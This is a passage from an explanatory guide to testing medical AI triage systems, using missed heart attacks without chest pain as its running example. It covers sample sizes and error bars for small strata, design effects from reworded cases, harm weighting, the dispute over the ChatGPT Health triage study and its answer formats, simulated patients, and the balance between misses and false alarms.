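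The example audit earlier used at least 20 cases per cell. That is enough to expose a gross problem, since a system that misses 20% of a stratum has a 99% chance of missing at least one of 20 cases, but it is too few to show that a system is safe. Requiring 59 cases in each of the eight heart attack strata proposed earlier would take 472 different heart attack cases, before counting any harmless cases. An evaluator with a smaller budget can test fewer strata at that size or accept a weaker claim about each.

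Small strata also need error bars suited to small samples. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem, a result about large samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this interval for evaluations with many questions. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested it on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and found it too narrow. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. When a system makes no errors, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the error rate is known exactly.

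Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which still gives sensible results near 0% and 100%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results on 15 to 100 cases, and his software reports no statistics for fewer than 15. For samples this small, both papers advise against bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the test's own cases. The Wilson interval for the miss rate runs from 9% to 39% if the system misses 5 of 25 cases, and from 15% to 26% if it misses 40 of 200.

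The Bayesian method also works for a weighted total. For each stratum, the evaluator draws a plausible miss rate from a beta distribution with parameters 1 + misses and 1 + correct answers, then combines the draws using the weights. The evaluator repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the totals as the interval. Unlike the variance formula above, this method still includes some uncertainty about a stratum in which the system missed nothing.

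Some evaluators let early results decide how many cases to run. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, first tries 5% of the questions in each stratum, then assigns more to the strata where results vary most. This saves money when the goal is an accurate overall score, but it can leave dangerous cases undertested. In a stratum of 200 cases, the first 5% is 10 cases, and a system that misses 20% of cases has an 11% chance of getting all 10 right. The stratum would then look stable and might receive few further cases. Setting a minimum number of cases for every stratum prevents this.

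### Why reworded cases and repeated runs count for less

All these numbers count different cases, not rewordings of the same case. Suppose an evaluator writes one vignette about a breathless woman of 80 and rewords it 59 times. If the system gets every version right, the evaluator has learned that it handles this patient reliably, but has learned very little about how it handles other patients without chest pain. One published rate of missed emergencies, which the next section examines, is based on only two emergency scenarios.

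Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × rho

Here m is the number of versions of each base case. Rho, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between base cases. It is 0 if two versions of one case give results no more alike than two unrelated cases do, and 1 if all versions of a case give the same result. The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect, and it tells us how many unrelated cases would be equally informative.

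If a test set has 20 base cases without chest pain, each in ten versions, and rho is 0.74, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66. The 200 items then provide about as much information as 26 independent cases. At a miss rate of 20%, the standard error is 7.8 percentage points, compared with 2.8 if all 200 items were treated as independent. Writing a hundred versions of each case would raise the effective sample size only from 26 to 27.

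The value of 0.74 comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), which tested a small mathematics model on school problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Rho could be quite different for reworded medical vignettes. Qiu notes that it depends on both the model and the benchmark, so an evaluator should estimate it from earlier results or a pilot, preferably with at least 15 base cases. The estimate should come from within a stratum, because otherwise the difference between patients with and without chest pain would inflate it.

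Even a small rho matters when many cases share a source. Qiu found a rho of only 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. If the same value held for patients from the same hospital, 200 cases from four hospitals (50 from each) would have a design effect of 2.8 and give about as much information as 71 unrelated cases.

In another of Miller's examples, which resembles rewording, the mathematics benchmark MGSM translates 250 questions into several languages to make 2,500 items. Allowing for the shared questions made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 items gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. Miller's correction, known as clustered standard errors, works well with many base cases, but no correction fully makes up for a shortage of different cases. In Bowyer and colleagues' small simulated tests, clustered standard errors also gave intervals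 that were too narrow.

Running the same text several times raises the same problem. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran AI agents 64 times on each question of a benchmark called GAIA and found values of rho from 0.30 to 0.77. They split the variance of the average score into two parts:

variance = (variance between cases) / n + (variance between runs of one case) / (n × T)

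Here n is the number of cases and T is the number of runs of each. With a budget of 400 runs, the second part is the same however the evaluator divides them up, and only more cases will reduce the first. In their example, where differences between cases account for five times as much variance as differences between runs, 100 cases with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten cases with 40 runs each. (The paper also gives a simpler formula that divides by the total number of runs. It treats the runs as independent, so it should not be used here.)

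A simple way to analyse repeated runs is to average the results for each base case and treat each average as one observation. *scBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyse biological data, does this with three runs of each of its 394 tasks. An evaluator can treat reworded versions the same way. Counting a case as missed if any of ten runs misses it is a stricter but reasonable safety standard. However, Qiu found that widening the intervals by the design effect did not work for a similar score based on the best of 16 attempts, so an evaluator using this standard would need to check that method separately.

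Running each case a few times is still useful because it will show whether the system gives the same patient different advice on different days. *New Report* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes a system's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Many runs of a few cases can measure the first very precisely. An evaluator who wants to know how many future patients a system will miss needs the second, which requires testing more patients' cases.

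More complex statistical models can share information between cases. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes one that pulls the estimate for a thinly tested item towards the average of the others, while *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a related model to estimate how much performance varies between wordings of a prompt. Sharing information helps on a small budget, but it can hide the failures that atypical cases are meant to expose. If 475 cases with chest pain and 25 without go into one model, it may pull the estimated miss rate for the 25 down towards 2%. The evaluator should therefore share information only within a stratum.

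Readers can judge these choices only if the evaluator reports them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a checklist for reporting how evaluators chose the numbers of cases and runs, what size of difference they could detect, and whether they assumed that results were independent. For each stratum, the evaluator should report the number of base cases as well as the number of items.

### Weighting by harm as well as frequency

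Frequency weights treat every missed heart attack as equally bad. An evaluator who disagrees can give each stratum a harm weight, H, for the damage that a typical miss does:

expected harm = sum over strata of W × p × H

Suppose system A has the miss rates from the running example, 2% with chest pain and 20% without, and system B has miss rates of 4% and 15%. In the table, a miss with chest pain counts as 1 unit of harm, and a miss without chest pain counts as either 1 or 7 units.

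| Share without chest pain | Harm of a miss without chest pain | System A, harm per 10,000 heart attacks | System B, harm per 10,000 heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 380 | 510 |
| 10% | 7 | 1,580 | 1,410 |
| 35% | 1 | 830 | 785 |

System A is better in the first row and worse in the other two, so changing either kind of weight can change which system looks safer.

The 7 comes from the emergency registry described earlier, in which patients without pain were about seven times as likely to die in hospital as those with typical chest pain. It is probably too high for a harm weight, because it also reflects those patients' greater age. The weight should measure the extra harm a miss causes, which is the difference in outcome between patients whose heart attacks doctors missed and similar patients whose heart attacks they recognised promptly. That difference is much harder to measure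 than a death rate.

Harm weights also involve a value judgement. If harm means deaths, missing the 80-year-old woman's heart attack may count for more than missing a 45-year-old man's, because she is more likely to die of it. His may count for more if harm means years of life lost, because he had more years ahead of him. A developer could have good reasons to choose the second measure and end up with a score that hardly changes when the AI fails on the oldest patients.

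Different people should set the weights for frequency and for harm. Frequency is a factual matter, so epidemiologists should set those weights, using data on the people who will use the system. Clinicians can estimate what a miss does to a patient, but patients, and the health service or regulator accountable for the system's use, should have a say in how to compare one kind of harm with another. The developer should not set the weights alone, because it has an interest in the result. Whoever sets the weights should publish them before the test, since anyone who has seen the miss rates can choose weights that make a system look good. Official practice is still unsettled. NIST's description of its pilot method for evaluating AI lists the weighting of indicators among the things it intends to explore.

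Until there is an agreed method, the safest course is to report the frequency-weighted miss rate first and the harm-weighted result separately, along with its weights. An evaluator can also set a maximum miss rate for each stratum, so that a good result on common cases cannot make up for a dangerous one on rare cases.

### Strata whose frequency nobody knows

For some presentations, there is no usable estimate of frequency. With eight strata, giving each the same weight still assumes that each accounts for one heart attack in eight. Leaving out a stratum that has no estimate gives it a weight of zero in the average, which assumes that it accounts for no heart attacks.

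An upper limit on the share of atypical cases is often enough for weighting them. Suppose a system misses 40% of heart attacks in which the only symptom is throat discomfort, and cardiologists are confident that these are at most 2% of all heart attacks. Including them would raise an overall miss rate of 8.3% to at most 8.9%. Evaluators can therefore use the average without knowing the exact share, but they should report the 40% separately.

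When the choice between two systems depends on an unknown share, the evaluator can calculate the share at which the choice changes. If all misses count equally and W is the share of heart attacks without chest pain, systems A and B perform equally well when 2 + 18W = 4 + 11W, which gives W = 2/7, or about 29%. System A misses fewer heart attacks than system B below that share and more above it. A hospital choosing between them needs to know only whether the share among its own patients is likely to exceed 29%, not whether it is 10% or 20%.

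## Choosing how the AI system is asked

After choosing and weighting the cases, the evaluator must decide how to present each one to the AI system. The evaluator can make the system pick a lettered option or let it answer in its own words, and can choose whether to let it ask questions first. These choices can turn a miss into a correct answer, as a 2026 dispute over ChatGPT Health showed.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

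OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health version of its chatbot for the general public, on 7 January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues report a test that they began two days later. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They then varied four features of these 60 vignettes in every combination:

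- the patient's race (Black or white)
- the patient's sex
- whether the patient passed on someone's remark, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious"
- whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care, such as limited insurance

That gave 16 versions of each vignette and 960 responses. Three physicians set the reference answers on a four-level scale. At level A the patient can stay at home, at B an appointment in the coming weeks is enough, at C a doctor should see the patient within 24 to 48 hours, and at D the patient needs the emergency department. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

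The prompt resembled an exam question. The system had to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions.

When only one level was correct, the system chose it in 93% of responses at level B and 77% at level C, but in only 35% at level A and 48% at level D. It therefore under-triaged 52% of emergencies (level D), which became the headline result.

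### What the 52% is based on

The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, and those 64 responses cover only two emergencies. One is a worsening asthma attack. The other is diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who lacks insulin. In their supplement, Ramaswamy and colleagues give the results for each vignette:

| Emergency | Version | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
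| Asthma attack | With measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | With measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | Both versions of each | 0 of 128 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the four classic emergencies in the last row later in January, after a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies. If all six emergencies count equally, the under-triage rate is 17%. They suggest that the system recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how an illness will develop. The results fit that explanation, but two scenarios are too few to establish it.

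The 64 responses also contain much less information than 64 separate patients would. The system under-triaged 28 of 32 asthma responses and 5 of 32 ketoacidosis responses, which implies a rho of about 0.67. The design effect explained earlier is then 1 + 31 × 0.67, or about 22, so the 64 responses carry about as much information as three unrelated emergencies. The standard error rises from 6 percentage points to 29, and the 95% Wilson interval widens from 40–63% to about 13–88%. Two scenarios give only a very rough estimate of rho, but even with a rho of 0.3, the responses would be equivalent to only about six emergencies. One peer reviewer similarly objected that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations do not affect its answers.

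The test also provides almost no evidence about missed heart attacks. Its two heart scenarios were new chest pain on exertion, for which the right answer was to see a doctor within 48 hours, and harmless palpitations. The system did not under-triage either one, but no scenario described a heart attack without chest pain.

Swapping the patient's sex had no significant effect. Among clear cases at levels C and D, the system under-triaged 19 of 112 responses about women and 16 of 112 about men. The odds ratio was 1.96, with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the true odds of under-triage for women could be anywhere from about half to about 7.5 times those for men. A sex swap also cannot detect misses caused by symptoms that are more common in women.

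Of the four features, only the remark from a friend or relative had a significant effect. In borderline cases, it raised the share of answers that differed from the system's usual one fourfold, from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). The published odds ratio is higher, at 11.7, because it compares versions of the same vignette, and it does not mean that the share rose twelvefold. The abstract attributes the effect to people who played down the symptoms, although some of the remarks were false alarms. Of all 40 changed answers, 21 moved towards less urgent care.

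A remark like this is still worth adding to some atypical cases. The 80-year-old woman's daughter might well say her mother has only caught a cold, and physicians may consider such a case borderline.

### Choosing a letter or answering freely

In March 2026, David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera replied that the format of the test, not the ability of the models, caused the failures. The revised version of their paper, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), adds a larger experiment and no longer makes that claim.

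Their original experiment put 17 scenarios to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models answered 63.6% correctly with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% when they received ordinary messages and could answer freely, a gain of 6.4 points before rounding. The effect was much larger for one asthma scenario, which each model answered 25 times in each format:

| Model | Recommended emergency care, choosing a letter | Recommended emergency care, answering freely |
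|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

This proves that the format can decide the result, but 25 runs of one scenario are not enough to tell how often it does. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Language models wrote the 17 scenarios under a physician's direction, and the ketoacidosis patient was much sicker than the original one. The exam-style prompt came with standing instructions that the ordinary messages lacked, so format was not the only difference between them. The researchers also tested the underlying models rather than ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region.

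Results on the original prompts were mixed. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for all 16 versions of the symptoms-only asthma vignette and all 16 of the ketoacidosis one. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for only 7 of the asthma versions and 9 of the ketoacidosis versions. Those 9 were all eight ketoacidosis versions without a friend's or relative's remark and only one of the eight with it, so such remarks can matter in clear emergencies too. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues removed the exam instructions from the original asthma prompt, GPT-5.2's advice became less urgent, the opposite of what happened with their own scenario.

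### The same vignettes in four formats

The larger experiment used six models and all 60 original vignettes, without the 16 variations. A language model rewrote each vignette as a patient might phrase it, and a physician checked the rewrites and had eight replaced. The six models answered both the original and the patient's wording in two formats, by choosing a letter and by writing a free-text answer. Two language models acted as judges and converted the free-text answers into letters.

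Overall accuracy differed little. It was lowest, at 78.7%, when the models answered the patient's wording freely, and highest, at 84.4%, when they answered the same wording with a letter. The original prompt scored 81.8%, slightly better than ordinary messages with free answers, which had beaten the exam-style prompt in the 17-scenario experiment. The differences were much larger on the four vignettes that produced the 52% figure. The table shows how often the models under-triaged those vignettes, using the average of the two judges' ratings for free answers.

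| Vignette | Original prompt, letter | Original wording, free answer | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 67% | 83% | 100% | 83% |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0% | 50% | 63% | 0% |
| Asthma, with measurements | 0% | 8% | 38% | 0% |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All four | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

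The 50% is close to the original headline figure, but none of those answers to the patient's wording told the patient to wait until the next day. A typical answer to the ketoacidosis patient was to check glucose and ketones now, see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The judges often counted this as C ("within 24 to 48 hours") because the scale has no level between that and "emergency department now". The two judges also disagreed on six free answers to the original wording of that vignette, with one counting one answer as emergency advice and the other counting five.

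Physicians also disagreed about whether the asthma patient needed the emergency department. The three who set the original reference answers thought so, but the physician who audited a sample of the answers thought it was not necessarily needed. An evaluator therefore has to decide before the test whether "see a doctor today" counts as a miss, and should include that level in the scale. For a suspected heart attack, it should count as a miss because the patient needs an ECG immediately.

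Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected a separate response for each format, so they cannot tell how much of the difference between formats came from changes in the advice and how much came from the scoring. An evaluator could separate the two by letting the system answer freely and then asking it which letter matches its advice. If the judges choose a different letter for the same answer, the difference comes from the scoring.

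Experiments on smaller models suggest that the format acts mainly when the model chooses its answer. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise*, used the same 60 vignettes with three models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Having to choose a letter lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 71.7% to 55.0%, but raised that of the larger Gemma 3 12B from 71.7% to 81.7%. While the models read a vignette, a simple classifier could tell from their internal activity whether it was an emergency, almost equally well in both formats. At the point where the answer began, the signal was weaker in two of the three models. (The classifier shows that the information was present, not that the models used it.)

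Shuffling which letter stood for which advice raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy to 69.8%, almost the same as with free-text answers. So if a test has to use letters, the evaluator should vary which advice each letter stands for.

The instructions a product gives its model also matter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues put a triage instruction before the patient's messages and asked the models to choose one of four levels of care. GPT-5.3 Instant's score rose from 74.2% for free answers without the instruction to 90.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 66.7%. They ran this test only once per case, but the results are a good reason to test the finished product and not only the model inside it.

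### How the original researchers and OpenAI responded

A peer reviewer had raised the same objection and suggested letting the system give open-ended answers. In the published review file, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had tried no other prompt and that fixed categories make results reproducible and leave less to interpretation. The disagreement between the two judges supports their point about fixed categories. They conceded that people do not normally use a chatbot this way and that a forced choice could suppress more hedged advice, but argued that real users, who give less complete information, were unlikely to get better results.

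According to Pulse, a British news site for health professionals, OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. OpenAI also said that it continuously updates the model.

Newer models have done better on other cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports how models answered questions about respiratory illness. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of its 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 50 and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. The cases and the scoring differ, so these figures do not show how much ChatGPT Health itself has improved.

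### Letting the system ask questions

In the larger experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of the free answers made urgent care depend on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient. These figures are approximate because the researchers counted such answers by searching for keywords. Ending a test after one message means judging the start of a conversation as if it were the final advice.

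Conditional advice is especially risky for atypical patients. Suppose the system tells the 80-year-old woman to rest and to call an ambulance if she develops chest pain. She has no chest pain and may never develop any, so she will stay at home, even though a judge might consider the advice careful. The evaluator should work out what the advice means in her case and score that.

How much the patient reveals also affects the result. In the headache simulation described earlier, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe advice much more often when it received only a fifth of the history. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added measurements to vignettes about patients who could stay at home, over-triage fell from 95% to 34%. But extra information does not always help. In the ketoacidosis case, the added measurements increased under-triage from 0 to 5 of 16 responses, and some of those responses described the patient's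 normal results as reassuring.

Irrelevant test results can change how an AI system responds. One vignette described a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although such results have no bearing on his risk of suicide. In another suicide scenario, the banner appeared more often with results than without, so the effect had no consistent direction.

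Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting the system ask questions and scripting the patient's answers in advance. For the 80-year-old woman, the opening message could be "I'm 80 and I've been short of breath since yesterday. I feel washed out." The earlier vignette also included a sentence saying that she had no chest pain, but patients probably seldom volunteer symptoms they don't have. In a conversation, that fact belongs in the script:

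| If the system asks about | The patient answers |
|---|---|
| Pain, pressure or tightness in the chest | "No, nothing like that." |
| Other illnesses | "Diabetes and high blood pressure." |
| Sweating | "My daughter says I was sweating on Monday night." |
| Pulse or oxygen level | "I can't measure that." |
| Anything the script does not cover | "I'm not sure." |

A person or a simple program can match the questions to the answers. The evaluator sets the same maximum number of questions for every system and scores each system's final advice. Recording the system's questions also helps explain its mistakes. If it never asked about sweating or other illnesses, it may have missed the heart attack because it lacked information, but if it received all the answers and still suggested a chest infection, the fault lies in how it used them.

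A script keeps conversations comparable, but it will not cover every sensible question. If several systems ask about something the script leaves out, the evaluator should add an answer from the patient's file and run all the systems again.

### Real people and simulated patients

Unlike scripted patients, real people may not answer clearly or follow the advice they get. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and health websites. Everyone then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

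When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right level in at most 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on the level of care and worse on the conditions. (This is the evaluation that Breda and colleagues cite for the drop to 34.5% mentioned earlier.)

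Information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. The larger loss came afterwards, as at most 34.5% of participants listed a relevant condition. Conversations mentioned about two possible conditions on average, only a third of which were correct, and participants were not good at choosing among them.

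These results complicate the argument that a natural conversation gives a system a fairer chance. A conversation lets the system fill gaps in the story, but it also lets the person leave things out or misunderstand the advice. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were not ill, and someone who feels breathless may describe it differently from someone who has read about it. Bean and colleagues note that they used common conditions and that results might differ for less typical presentations.

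Language models that play the patient are cheaper than real participants, but in this study they were a poor substitute. When Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the patient, the simulated patients listed a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right level of care or all chose a wrong one. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to that of real people. An evaluator who uses simulated patients should therefore compare a sample of their conversations with those of real people before relying on the results.

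A test with real people should record both the system's final advice and what the person decides to do. If the system tells the woman to call an ambulance and she decides to wait, the system has recognised the danger but failed to persuade her. A developer needs to distinguish this from a failure to recognise the danger, because the two problems have different remedies.

### Judging an early list of diagnoses

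Many conversations begin before anyone has enough information for a single diagnosis. A doctor then draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the symptoms. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on this and later steps. They collected 16,254 responses to 29 vignettes, revealing the information in stages. Given all the information, every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study. But every model failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis.

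The 80% failure rate sounds worse than it is because the scoring was very strict. According to 2 Minute Medicine, any answer that was not fully correct counted as a failure. If a question expects five diseases and a model names each of them 70% of the time, independently of the others, it will name all five only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). It will fail the other 83%, even though its lists usually contain most of the right diseases. Bean and colleagues instead gave full credit for one relevant condition. This difference could explain much of the contrast between their 94.9% and the high failure rates reported by Rao and colleagues.

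The models in the study by Rao and colleagues also range in age from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5 and Grok 4, and newer ones generally did better. The contrast between early and late steps is still a useful warning, because a test that supplies the ECG and troponin results sets a much easier task than recognising that the patient needs an ECG.

Neither way of scoring a list works well for missed heart attacks. Giving full marks for any relevant condition would reward a system that lists only a chest infection for the 80-year-old woman. Strict scoring would fail a system that lists a heart attack but omits a minor lung disease. For each dangerous case, the evaluator should check whether the list includes the dangerous disease and whether the advice would lead to the right test in time. The advice matters more, because a system can include a heart attack at the end of a long list and still advise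 the woman to rest.

### A rule for choosing the format

The main test format should match how people will use the system, including who supplies the information, what the system may ask and what form its answer takes. An evaluator can add other formats to learn why the system fails, but the headline miss rate should come from the main one.

| How people will use the system | Main format | Useful addition |
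|---|---|---|
| The public describes symptoms to a chatbot | Patient's own words, questions allowed, scripted answers, free advice | Real people on a subset of cases |
| A nurse enters findings and the software returns an urgency level | The same form and the same levels as the product | Free answers, to show the reasons for a level |
| A doctor asks for possible diagnoses | Clinical notes from the patient's arrival, released in stages | A version with all results, to test final diagnosis |

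By this rule, requiring the system to answer with a letter is the wrong main format for testing a public chatbot but a reasonable one for hospital software that has to assign an urgency level. This format also takes the least work to score, so an evaluator can use it for frequent checks between full tests. Free answers need judges to score them, and physicians should check the judges' decisions on a sample that includes every stratum. The evaluator should publish the exact prompt, the script and the scoring rules with the results.

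### Checking that the ranking of strata holds

An evaluator usually wants to say that a system misses one kind of patient more often than another. To make sure that the format did not create the difference, the evaluator runs the same cases in at least one other format and checks whether the groups of cases still rank in the same order by miss rate. The test set in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) would suit this check because it includes separate high-risk, borderline and atypical vignettes.

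The four emergency vignettes in the larger experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues show how the check works. The symptoms-only asthma case had the highest under-triage rate in all four formats, so that finding did not depend on the format. The under-triage rate for the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case was 0% whenever the models chose a letter, but 50% or more when they answered freely. Testing only with lettered choices would have suggested, perhaps wrongly, that the models handled this case safely.

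The order can hold even when the rates change a good deal. In this invented extension of the running example, the system misses more heart attacks without chest pain in every format:

| Format | Miss rate with chest pain | Miss rate without chest pain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with scripted answers (main format) | 2% | 20% | 18 points |
| One message, free answer | 6% | 31% | 25 points |
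| One message, letter | 1% | 9% | 8 points |

The evaluator can say that, however the system is asked, it misses heart attacks without chest pain more often than those with it. The size of the gap depends on how the system is asked, so the evaluator should report the range of 8 to 25 points along with the 18-point figure.

When strata are small, chance alone can reverse which one has the higher miss rate. If the true miss rates are 5% and 10% and each stratum has 59 cases, about one test in nine will show them in the wrong order even if the format has no effect. With true rates of 2% and 20%, this would almost never happen. A reversal between formats is therefore evidence of a format effect only if the difference between strata in each format is larger than chance would explain.

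If a reversal passes that test, the evaluator should read the answers to the cases that changed. The cause may be the scoring, for example if judges count "see a doctor today" as a miss in one stratum but not in another. If so, the evaluator can correct the rule and rescore every answer. If the advice changed, the claim about which patients the system misses most holds only for the format tested, and the result from the main format is the one that applies to users.

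## Scoring misses against false alarms

A system that sends everyone to hospital would pass a test made up only of emergencies, so the test needs harmless cases too. The evaluator has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each heart attack caught. A false alarm is advice to seek emergency care for a case that does not need it, and the false alarm rate is one minus specificity.

### Choosing mimics

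The harmless cases should match the heart attack patients in age and main symptom, because systems tend to fail on cases that look alike. *Multimodal large language models miss two-thirds of STEMIs on electrocardiograms* (2026), presented at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in August, reports that the models raised false alarms mainly on normal ECGs and on ECGs that resemble those of an ST-elevation heart attack.

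Some researchers test only on patients whose conditions mimic the target disease. Powerful Medical's *Specificity of the occlusion myocardial infarction trained PMcardio Queen of Hearts* (2026) describes a study of the company's ECG-reading program in patients with inflammation of the heart or the sac around it, which can change the ECG much as a blocked artery does. Testing on these patients is demanding for specificity, but it cannot measure how often the program misses a blocked artery.

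A mimic can also be too similar to the real emergency to test for false alarms. Suppose two breathless women of 80 give the same account, but one is having a heart attack and the other has a chest infection. No system can tell them apart, and both need an ECG. Sending the second woman to hospital is the right decision, so the evaluator should not score it as an error. A mimic that counts towards the false alarm rate must include a fact that would let a careful doctor choose less urgent care. For example, the woman might have been equally breathless for two years and been examined by a cardiologist last week. Mimics without such a fact still help to estimate how many people a system would send to hospital.

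Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence applied to electrocardiogram to rule out acute myocardial infarction*, give a rough idea of how common these patients are. They studied 8,493 people with a suspected heart attack at 18 South Korean emergency departments:

| Main complaint | With a heart attack | Without one | Patients without, per heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical chest pain | 1,078 | 2,060 | 1.9 |
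| Atypical chest pain | 294 | 2,456 | 8.4 |
| Chest pain that seemed unrelated to the heart | 64 | 695 | 10.9 |
| Other symptoms | 151 | 1,695 | 11.2 |

At the same sensitivity and specificity, a system would therefore raise about six times as many false alarms per caught heart attack among patients with other symptoms as among those with typical chest pain. The true difference may be larger, because a doctor had to suspect a heart attack before a patient could enter the study. (Not everyone in the third column was harmless either, since 576 of them had unstable angina.)

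### False alarms at real frequencies

In the Californian records described earlier, some emergency patients were sent home with a diagnosis of chest pain or breathlessness. About 156 heart attacks followed every 100,000 such visits. Suppose a hospital has an AI system check all such patients before they leave. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it would catch about 140 of the 156 heart attacks and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms per 100,000 visits, so only about one alarm in 72 would be real.

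| Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | Missed | False alarms | False alarms per heart attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (sends everyone) | 0% | 156 | 0 | 99,844 | 639 |
| 99% | 50% | 155 | 1 or 2 | 49,922 | 323 |
| 90% | 90% | 141 | 15 | 9,984 | 71 |
| 70% | 99% | 109 | 47 | 998 | 9 |

The calculation assumes that all 156 heart attacks were recognisable at the visit, although some probably began later. After careful testing, the remaining heart attacks are even rarer. *Clinical Outcomes, Healthcare Utilization, and Cost* found only five within 30 days among 8,045 patients who went home without a raised troponin. In that group, the system with 90% sensitivity and specificity would raise about 179 false alarms for each heart attack it caught. In the Korean study, where 18.7% of patients had a heart attack, two-thirds of the system's alarms would be correct.

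Published false alarm figures need checking, because their denominators vary. Healthcare in Europe reports that in an American registry of 1,032 patients, the Queen of Hearts program found 553 of 601 confirmed ST-elevation heart attacks on the first ECG, while standard triage found 427. It gives false positive rates of 7.9% for the program and 41.8% for standard triage. But the 41.8% is 431 false positives divided by all 1,032 patients, whereas the usual false positive rate (one minus specificity) divides by only the patients without a heart attack.

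CRTonline (2025) also reports that the program did equally well with unconventional symptoms. That is encouraging, but the registry appears to include only patients whom someone already suspected of having a heart attack, so it would leave out a woman who went home with antibiotics.

### Deciding what trade is acceptable

Lee and colleagues cite a survey in which clinicians considered a miss rate of 1% or less acceptable. That limit could apply to the share of heart attacks missed or to the share of cleared patients who have a heart attack. At its most cautious threshold, the Korean AI cleared 697 patients, six of whom had a heart attack. Those six were 0.86% of the cleared patients but 0.4% of the heart attacks. An evaluator should apply the limit to the share of heart attacks missed, because the share of cleared patients can make a dangerous system look safe, as shown earlier. The evaluator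 should also set a separate limit for false alarms.

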